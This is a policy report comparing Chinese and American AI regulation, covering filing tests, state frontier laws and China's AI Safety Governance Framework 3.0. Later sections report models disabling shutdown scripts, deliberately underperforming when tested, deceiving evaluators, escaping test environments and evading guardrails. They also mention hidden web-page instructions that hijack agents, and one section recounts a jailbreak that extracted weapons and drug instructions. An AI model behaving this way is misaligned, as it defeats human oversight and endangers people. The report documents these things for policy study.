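According to CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European and transatlantic policy, China's growing number of AI laws partly serves to bring companies back into line if they become disruptive. CEPA notes that when the Party cracked down on its technology companies in 2020 and 2021, it used a 2008 antitrust law that it had not previously enforced. AI laws with this purpose would still bind developers, which is enough to refute the regulation version of the claim, but they would protect safety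 only as the Party defines it.

### A different ranking of risks

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks American safety experts too often assume that China shares their fears. In a September 2026 essay for the *New York Times*, he writes that the Chinese government worries about deepfakes of political leaders and chatbots that say the "wrong" things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. He says it also worries about users who become psychologically dependent on chatbots, about children, and about any unrest that could grow into a movement against the Party.

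Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, adds unemployment to this list. He finds that fear of losing work to AI has risen sharply in China over the past two years, among ordinary people and apparently senior officials. The Party is now also worried about the public's fear, which fits Chan's view that social stability comes first.

Chan says the belief that runaway AI is far off comes from China's shortage of computing power. Chinese companies, like American ones, are trying to use AI to build better AI, but their progress is slower. He sees "some, limited signs" that Beijing's view is changing. Officials took notice when Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusual skill at cyberattacks, and Xi mentioned "loss of control" in July 2026.

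This reply corrects the idea that Chinese leaders don't care about AI safety, but it gives supporters of a slowdown little reason to expect China to join one. Chan asks why China would agree to slow down if it doesn't think a crisis is close, and notes that Chinese companies are trying to move faster to catch up. He recommends something much smaller than a treaty. Each government would first acknowledge how the other sees the risks, and they could then work together on dangers both want to prevent, such as terrorists using AI to create viruses.

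Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argued on the Trivium China Podcast in October 2026 that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. In her view, Beijing's dismissive reaction to Amodei's essay hides how much AI regulation it is already planning. Beijing may still restrict Chinese companies for its own reasons even if it rejects an American company's plan for pacing.

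Schaefer's hardest case is open-weight models. About 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face (those adapted from existing models) now use a Chinese model as their base. Openness has become part of China's geopolitical position, so restricting it for safety would weaken that position. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind. But judging from its conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic, she expects that it would then close itself off and not share what had happened. If she is right, China could take a danger very seriously and still cooperate poorly with other countries in dealing with it.

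Alex Colville of the China Media Project accepts that China has many rules but doubts that its priorities are what foreign admirers think. His late 2025 essay responds to a *Nature* article that called China the world leader in AI governance. He and his colleagues used a simple, years-old trick to bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek and Alibaba models, and obtained instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. OpenAI had blocked the same trick long before, and it closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt.

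This was an informal test of a few models, and Colville acknowledges that people can break through safeguards everywhere. Still, it exposes a gap in the reply that China regulates more, because Chinese companies had failed to block something that companies in a country with few AI rules had blocked. The Chinese content standard did not require this protection, so its absence mainly shows that companies build what regulators test for, rather than that companies do better without laws, as an opponent of regulation might conclude.

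Colville expects the government to choose "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict. It wants AI in 70 percent of the economy and society within two years, and he recalls that provincial officials ignored environmental rules when Beijing demanded growth. He also counts political filtering as a danger, so a Chinese model could become less safe by the standards of a free society as it complies better with Chinese law. Chan describes much the same official priorities without judging them, but Colville sees them as a reason not to let China lead international AI governance.

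An October 2026 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, rejects the popular generalisations that China is intrinsically less concerned about AI risk and that it is now "safety-pilled", or converted to the cause of AI safety. The second claim returns whenever Xi gives a speech on the subject. The writer, who lived in Beijing, met many talented people there who would gladly have worked on AI safety full-time but could find almost no jobs, and concludes that the main obstacle is material, not ideological.

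Part of the obstacle is a 2016 law that requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Within a few years, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad to getting about that share at home. Chinese donors gave $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion from American donors, and they prefer established causes such as health and education. The author estimates that Western philanthropy spends $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, while independent safety work in China "has basically no money".

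State bodies therefore do most of the safety research, alongside their other duties. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier-safety research, also builds its own models. ChinaTalk considers such work valuable but thinks a state-run field leaves little room for unpopular ideas. The philanthropic comparison omits government and company spending, so it can't measure each country's total effort. It does show why a shortage of Chinese safety research is weak evidence of indifference, since many people who care about the subject can't make a living from it.

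### Who gains from saying that China regulates AI

American supporters of regulation have used China's example since at least 2024. That September, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a column in the Taipei Times (2024) contrasted Beijing's activity with federal inaction in Washington. It suggested that American regulators "take a leaf out of China's playbook" by writing narrow laws against known risks and working with companies on more distant, existential ones. A line like that can easily obscure Sheehan's caution about imitation. The columnist wanted to borrow China's method without its censorship, but the 2023 rules get much of their force from the Party's determination to control speech.

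Beijing gains from the same comparison because it makes China look like the responsible power. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that China "has repeatedly demonstrated that it is open to international dialogue" on AI safety. In September 2026, Qi reported in the state-run Global Times that Chinese experts said Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who opposed a moratorium were both trying to contain China. The experts called for "open, inclusive governance" instead.

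Colville found the motive stated openly in an official expert commentary on the CAC's new AI safety framework, which said the framework would help to "gain international trust" and lay the foundation for Chinese AI to expand abroad. He also accuses well-connected groups, including Concordia AI, of amplifying China's promises. Concordia, Tse's firm, is in a field that does benefit when foreigners take Chinese safety efforts seriously.

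Beijing's wish to be trusted gives it more reason to invest in what foreigners can see, such as frameworks, conferences and new international bodies, than in safeguards that no outsider checks. Wanting trust doesn't make its safety policy insincere.

### The dispute over Sanders's panel

American and Chinese speakers both used the counterclaim at a public discussion of AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on April 29, 2026. The speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, by video from China, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is a member of the committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that all four agreed that prominent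 warnings of human extinction were not exaggerated.

Critics attacked the event before it began. Fox News said Sanders was "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" and stressed the speakers' ties to the state. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. The *Washington Post* ran an editorial calling Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, which includes a transcript.

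Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, made the most serious accusation. Transformer quotes him as saying that there was a coordinated Chinese propaganda campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders who called for more regulation were "walking right into it".

In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders answers critics of the guest list by saying that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. Tegmark added on the panel that cooperation does not require trust. He said Reagan and Gorbachev had little trust in each other, but each knew that nuclear war would be suicide. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. That made it harder to argue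 that merely discussing the subject with Chinese experts served Beijing.

The remaining possibility is that the speakers used the occasion to advertise China. The transcript offers some evidence for and against this. Xue described a "multi-layer system" of regulation that had supported Chinese innovation "in a balanced way". He presented rules on online information as protection for children and society and did not mention censorship. His institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance, later publicised the event in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) as a joint warning by leading scholars of both countries.

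Other remarks seem unlikely as propaganda. Xue said Chinese regulation still had weaknesses. Zeng mentioned a call to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported. He said nobody yet had a practical way to keep such a system safe. A halt would bind Chinese developers as well as American ones. Even if Kelly is right about a campaign against data centres, Zeng could still be right about superintelligence, which American scientists also fear.

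The panel also produced one of the best short examples of the reply that China regulates more. Sanders said AI companies were arguing that laws to protect children would make America lose the race. Zeng pointed out that ten Chinese ministries had just issued rules restricting humanlike AI companions for children. American companies can still object to such a law, but not on the grounds that their Chinese competitors don't face one.

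After the panel, in a statement of May 11, Sanders urged Trump and Xi to let leading scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour. Tse had discussed shared red lines and plans for emergencies in an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Americans could support either idea without believing that China is a model of regulation.

### Where the positions part

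Nobody who has looked at Chinese law seriously disputes that China has binding AI rules, but people disagree about what the rules are for and how strictly officials apply them. Sheehan calls them burdensome, while Xue told Sanders's panel that China tries to avoid heavy punishment except where there is clear danger to the public interest. Both could be right if developers face demanding checks before release and lenient treatment afterwards.

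Tse and Chan interpret similar signs of official attention differently. Tse calls AI safety a political priority. Chan, writing a year later and after several serious incidents, still ranks catastrophe well below political and social risks. They disagree partly about what "safety" means and partly about whether speeches and plans have led officials to demand anything new of developers.

Colville and Bessent agree that the safeguards on Chinese models are weak. Bessent therefore wants American laboratories to stay ahead, while Colville wants foreigners to judge China by how its models perform. Sheehan's argument is about how regulation affects competition, so it would still hold even if they were right about the safeguards.

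People who agree that China takes AI risk seriously disagree about whether it would reciprocate a slowdown. Chan gives reasons to expect it to refuse. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) write that the government's public response was harsh, but that Chinese technology and policy specialists were sceptical of the idea rather than rejecting it. Krueger told Sanders's panel that "what about China?" was one of the two objections he heard most often, and that nobody could persuade him that Washington had ever seriously asked Beijing to stop.

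Finally, they disagree about how much this should decide American policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects each country to make the most important decisions on its own, out of national and political self-interest, though it thinks talks could still make systems safer and ease the race. Qian doubts that better information about China will be enough. In Washington, she heard several people say that a bigger lead would make them comfortable with pacing, but no one had a clear answer when she asked how big it had to be.

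## What Chinese law requires of AI developers, compared with American law

China has binding AI rules, contrary to Scott Jennings's complaint about "zero regulation". The harder questions are what those rules require, which models they don't cover, and whether American law is stricter about catastrophic harm.

China has no general AI law like the European Union's AI Act. Regulators have instead issued narrower rules. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted a general law, most recently at Nanjing University in April 2026. But according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), two articles in state media that month argued against passing one for now, partly because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

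### The binding rules in order

| Subject | In force from | Who bears the duty | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 1, 2022 | Online services that recommend or rank content | File details of the algorithm with the CAC and explain it to users | Warning; fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a serious or uncorrected breach |
| Deepfakes | January 10, 2023 | Providers of tools that generate or alter media | Label the output and verify users' identities | Set by other laws |
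| Generative AI | August 15, 2023 | Providers of services to the mainland public | Keep illegal content out of data and answers; assess and file services that could sway opinion | Set by other laws; where they are silent, a warning, an order to correct the fault, or suspension |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Providers and online platforms | Attach visible and hidden labels | Set by other laws |
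| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | January 1, 2026 | Network operators | Protect networks and data | Up to 2 million yuan, or 10 million for critical infrastructure |
| Human-like services | July 15, 2026 | Providers of AI companions; app stores | Assess safety before launch, prevent addiction and protect minors | Suspension; fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

New rules add to the earlier ones. According to Latham & Watkins' guide for companies, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider of AI companions must still file its algorithm under the 2022 rules, label content and verify identities under the deepfake rules, and follow the 2023 rules on training data.

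The Chinese rules that affect AI developers most are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They make a provider legally responsible for what its model generates, as if the provider had produced the content itself. The provider must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect copyright and get consent to use personal information. If it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter. Inspectors can require it to explain where the training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

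An earlier draft would have made every provider apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version limits the assessment to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That clearly includes a general chatbot, but probably not a tool that removes photo backgrounds.

The final text mentions assessment and filing but does not expressly give the CAC a veto over new models. In practice, filing has worked like a licence, since companies have waited for regulators' permission before releasing a model. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research contrasting China's licensing of certain AI systems with the United States' tendency to prohibit particular conduct.

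The labelling rules extend the deepfake rules. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* says that AI-generated material must carry both an explicit label that people can see or hear and an implicit one that helps to trace it. These rules can reduce fraud and rumour, but they have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

The new Article 20 of China's amended Cybersecurity Law is the first mention of AI in a Chinese national law, but it mostly describes what the state will do and sets no specific test for developers to pass. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) lists support for basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power. The National Law Review (2025) adds ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and security oversight, and calls the provisions "principle-based".

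The amendment's larger fines matter more. Before 2026, an ordinary network operator that neglected its cybersecurity duties could be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,300). The maximum is now 2 million yuan if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the maximum has risen from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million). The Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, so AI providers could also face the higher fines, at least when they neglect a cybersecurity duty. The amendment also extends the law to any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity.

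The July 2026 rules cover services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and require a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses any other companion service. Providers must remind users every two hours that they have been talking for a long time. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must complete a safety assessment before launch and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it.

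Question-answering services, work assistants and customer-service bots are exempt unless they involve a continuing emotional relationship. AI Safety in China reports that regulators narrowed the scope after publishing a draft in December 2025. They also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation in an emergency, which would have been difficult for large services to meet. In both 2023 and 2026, the final rules were easier on companies than the drafts.

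A separate regulation from spring 2026 applies to research as well as products. Ten institutions, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review the ethics of AI projects before they begin. (Zeng Yi told Sanders's panel that ten ministries had issued the companion rules, but five agencies did. He may have been thinking of this regulation.) Some high-risk projects, including systems that can sway public opinion or make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake, need a second review by experts. State-backed bodies are still writing the standards for these reviews, so it is too early to say how demanding the reviews will be.

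### How a company registers a chatbot

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained a text chatbot in Chinese and English and wants to offer it to the public. Users could ask it about politics, so the company needs a security assessment and a filing. The tests are in GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that lists the 31 risks. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But the Standardization Administration of China wrote it to support filing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy regulators in some other way.

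1. **Check the sources of training data.** The start-up takes a random sample from each website or dataset it wants to use. If more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit.
2. **Filter and check the data.** The company filters everything before training. People then check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable, which allows 160 bad items in 4,000. Software checks at least 10 percent of all the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.
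3. **Test the answers.** From its bank of at least 2,000 questions, the company draws at least 1,000 and has people judge the chatbot's replies. It also draws at least 1,000 for software to judge. In each test, at least 90 percent of the replies must be free of all 31 risks.
4. **Test the refusals.** The company draws at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second.
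5. **Prepare the service.** The start-up needs a complaints channel, staff to monitor the service, and a way for users to keep their conversations out of future training. If this is a menu option, users must be able to reach it within four clicks.
6. **File the results.** The company submits its assessment report and files its algorithm. The standard's forerunner, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told providers to mark each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". They could do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency.
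7. **Wait for permission.** The Interim Measures set no deadline for a reply. The waits of several months that Sheehan describes date from the early days, and he thinks enforcement has since become much more streamlined.

Once the model has launched, the company must have a procedure for retesting it after each important upgrade. If the company later adds a virtual friend, the companion rules will require another assessment.

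Sheehan describes the 90 percent threshold as the share of questions a model must answer "correctly". But an evasive reply that gives the user no information can also pass, because it contains none of the 31 risks. The refusal test limits this tactic.

The pass marks also apply to the whole sample, not to each risk separately. A bank of 2,000 questions might include only 50 about terrorism, the minimum for that risk, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail all 25 and still be allowed another 75 failures elsewhere. The refusal test allows fewer failures. If a bank of 500 questions included the minimum of 20 on a risk, a draw of 300 would contain about 12 of them. The chatbot may wrongly answer no more than 15 questions in total, so it could answer all 12 and still pass. A regulator who noticed a cluster of failures could object even if the chatbot met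 the numerical thresholds.

The procedure is still a burden, particularly for a small company. CSET, which translated the standard, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

### What the Chinese rules leave out

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory could train the most capable model in the country and use it for its own research without having to file it under the Measures. A model sold only abroad would not have to be filed either. These exemptions make sense if the aim is to control what Chinese citizens read, but they leave a large gap in protection against losing control of an AI system, which could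 begin inside a laboratory.

The new ethics reviews may fill part of this gap because they apply before a project starts. But the developer's own committee can conduct the first review, and the high-risk categories describe a system's use only in broad terms. Reviewers could consider whether a model might help someone build a weapon, but the regulation sets no test for that risk.

Open-weight models are another difficulty because the Measures regulate people who use generative AI to provide a service, including through a programming interface, and don't mention developers that only release a model for download. A company that turns such a model into a public chatbot is clearly responsible for the chatbot. In 2024, National Technical Committee 260 gave developers an indirect reason to file their models when it told providers building on someone else's model to choose one that had already been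 filed. That instruction could influence which models Chinese companies use, but it has no force abroad.

The tests for filing a chatbot still do not cover dangerous capabilities. The same 2024 document did tell providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons. But this was a general instruction with no sample size or pass mark, and it does not appear in the 2025 national standard that followed. The omission does not prove that officials stopped worrying, since they have addressed these dangers in the advisory AI Safety Governance Framework and in plans for standards on AI agents.

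### Enforcement by campaign

The University of Turku finds that enforcement of China's AI rules intensified in 2025 and early 2026. Much of it comes through the CAC's *Qinglang* ("clean cyberspace") campaigns, in which officials focus on a set of announced problems for a limited period. The campaigns began with algorithm transparency and expanded to AI misuse, deepfakes and data security. The 3,500 removals that Tse cites came from one of these campaigns.

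Those removals also suggest that thousands of products had been breaking the rules until the campaign began. Local regulators have acted against services that were never filed. So registration before release is a strict legal requirement with many gaps in enforcement, and a small company may avoid it more easily than Alibaba or Baidu, whose chatbots every regulator knows.

Not all AI enforcement concerns safety, even in the Chinese sense. In February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation publicised five cases of unfair competition in the AI industry, including action against people who set up counterfeit DeepSeek websites. Action against counterfeit sites protects DeepSeek's business and customers but doesn't make its models safer.

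The fines are small for large companies such as ByteDance. Under the companion rules, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and it applies only when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The power to suspend a service is probably a better deterrent, because suspending a popular one would cost a large company far more. The companion rules also rely heavily on paperwork. Latham & Watkins report that provincial offices will review the assessment reports in writing once a year and may inspect a provider on site if it has failed to do an assessment.

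### American law: voluntary in Washington, binding in some states

American federal policy relies mainly on developers' consent. Companies can decline to join the testing programme that Trump created in June 2026. In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The companies are to police themselves (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), and no regulator can fine them for breaking the accord. A commentary in Caixin Global contrasts this approach with the compulsory filing that Chinese developers face, and notes that American states have been much more willing to regulate.

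California's SB 53, a binding law on frontier AI, took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.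 Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, is similar to the California law. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 will also require audits from 2028. The audits address the biggest weakness of the California law, which lets developers write their own plans and largely judge for themselves whether those plans are good enough.

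None of the three states has a system like China's, in which a developer files a model and waits for permission. California's law requires a company to disclose how it handles a danger and punishes it for making false statements or breaking its own plan. A company with an honest but weak plan could apparently release its model and still comply with the law.

### The attempt to override state law

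State AI laws would matter much less if the federal government overrode them, which is known as federal pre-emption. Opponents of state regulation tried to include a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

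In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the commission has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By the end of November, none of the main attempts to override state law had become a statute.

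Pressure from Washington can still lead a state to narrow its AI law without a federal statute to force it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then faced lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits, the state replaced the law with a narrower one based mainly on notices to the public. The privacy group complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

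The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers developers training models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its original text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On November 19 the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would not override stronger state rules.

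The politics have shifted in the states' favour. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on November 22 the National Governors Association called for a national framework that would leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children. But the governors would leave national and international risks to the federal government, and these could include the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, although the form of any AI legislation is still unclear.

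*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 debate in which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, divided responsibility in a similar way. He wanted Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years because, he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

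### Five separate comparisons

A single judgment about which country regulates AI "more" would hide large differences between one kind of rule and another.

| Scale | China | United States | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| National binding rules | More than half a dozen AI regulations | No comprehensive federal law | China |
| Power to block a release | Filing works as permission for public chatbots; regulators can suspend services | No equivalent in the federal programme or the state frontier laws | China |
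| Burden on companies | Data checks, thousands of test questions, filing and repeat tests | Plans, reports and, later, audits for a few large developers | China |
| Enforcement | Frequent removals, but in campaigns and with small fines | Larger possible fines, under laws that are new or not yet in force | Unclear |
| Duties tied to dangerous capabilities | No required test for weapons help or loss of control | Binding plans and incident reports in some states | American states |

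China has more AI rules than the United States only if state laws are excluded. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in the United States in 2025. The lobby wants a single national standard, so a high count helps its case. A law about a state agency's use of AI is also hardly equivalent to China's generative AI rules. Still, the figure shows that it is misleading to call America unregulated just because Congress has done little.

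China's clearest lead is its power to block a release. Chinese regulators can make a company wait before it launches a chatbot, and can order it to suspend the service later. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking Chinese rules. An American official who dislikes a model's test results under the June programme can try to persuade the developer to delay the release, but the programme doesn't give officials the power to force a delay.

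In China, a small company with a public chatbot has much the same basic duties as a large one, because the rules depend on how the service could affect public opinion. California's SB 53 applies according to computing power and revenue, so most American AI companies have no duties under it. An American company that operates nationally may still face awkward combinations of state rules. At the December debate, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, cited laws that require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. Complying can be costly, but it requires much less than the Chinese testing procedure for a general chatbot.

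Enforcement is harder to compare because Chinese authorities have removed many products, while California can impose a fine more than 30 times the maximum under China's companion rules. Neither fact shows how often developers break the rules undetected.

A few American states have recently begun to impose stricter duties than China does concerning dangerous capabilities. Their laws apply to models even before public release. Under SB 53, a large developer must assess catastrophic risk from using frontier models inside the company and regularly send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Interim Measures would not require a Chinese laboratory to report anything about an equally capable model that it kept for its own researchers.

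## Whether Chinese authorities take catastrophic risk seriously

China's compulsory chatbot tests do not cover loss of control or help with weapons. This could be because officials have never thought seriously about catastrophe, as the official-attention version of the claim asserts, or because they have thought about it but not yet imposed duties on developers. Documents and speeches from 2026 fit the second explanation much better, but they leave plenty of doubt about how highly officials prioritize catastrophic risk.

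### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The most detailed official statement is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee TC260 published on September 14 under the CAC's guidance. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems make themselves or their successors more capable. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

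TC260 then describes how models can depart from what their developers intended. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or get around its safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A boxed note gives examples from industry reports. Some models, when told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Still others escaped their test environments and broke into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

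The framework has a separate section on cyberattacks. TC260 warns that an unskilled attacker can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, and that an agent with a legitimate goal may decide on its own to attack a system. TC260 says that in severe cases such attacks could cause widespread incidents without warning.

Official attention to weapons is less consistent. The first version of the framework, in 2024, warned that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to produce. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews, says version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate. However, *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the government's white paper on arms control warned of risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but did not address other ways people could misuse AI for chemical, biological,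 radiological or nuclear weapons, or for cyberattacks.

Over three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 has moved from treating loss of control as a distant possibility towards treating it as a present problem. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares the first two versions. In 2024 TC260 could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, published in 2025, it added that such behaviour might follow a sudden leap in intelligence and adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". That version also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a European summary. Version 3.0 keeps the warning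 about loss of control and adds reported cases of models resisting shutdown or breaking out of tests.

TC260 also admits that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models, which China promotes, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because they are hard for outsiders to audit. A document written only to advertise Chinese AI would probably have left out the criticism of open-weight models.

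### A long list of other dangers

The chapter that covers models deceiving their evaluators also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. American chip controls are the obvious target, though TC260 doesn't name the United States.

According to OhmyNews, the framework also covers much that has little to do with frontier safety. The risks it lists include illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and pressure on carbon targets. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

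The framework lists so many dangers that the inclusion of loss of control does not show how much effort officials will devote to it. A ministry could put great effort into following the framework by filtering political content and replacing American chips, without working on loss of control. TC260 explicitly ranks the promotion of AI innovation and development as the "first priority", though it also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk.

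### What the framework asks of developers

TC260 asks developers to consider safety at every stage, from design to a product's withdrawal. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out that it even asks them to validate safety during training. That would help with models that companies use internally and never offer to the public, which the binding rules on generative AI do not cover.

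The advice on agents is more specific. OhmyNews likens it to managing an employee. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When the company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. These controls are useful against both accidents and agents that try to evade their operators, although such agents might also try to evade the controls.

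None of this has legal force. Wen Yuheng, a law professor who discussed the framework on state television, calls it "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may use, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Companies therefore have some reason to follow it, especially if they expect to need a regulator's approval later. But they could ignore the advice on deceptive models without breaking any law, and Zhao notes that the framework gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe training.

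Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre who was involved in the work, acknowledged another weakness. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, cites him as saying that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still urgently needed, as were tests for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components. TC260 can describe how a model might get around its guardrails, but by Wang's account China does not yet test those guardrails routinely.

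### From advice to rules on agents

Chinese authorities have moved fastest on AI agents. *AI Safety in China #26* traces the official response to OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on February 5. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about malicious plugins and hidden instructions on web pages that could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's name. The title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

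These warnings were mainly about leaks, fraud and hacking. They show that several Chinese agencies can respond within weeks to a danger they consider immediate, but are little evidence of how the agencies would handle one they consider remote.

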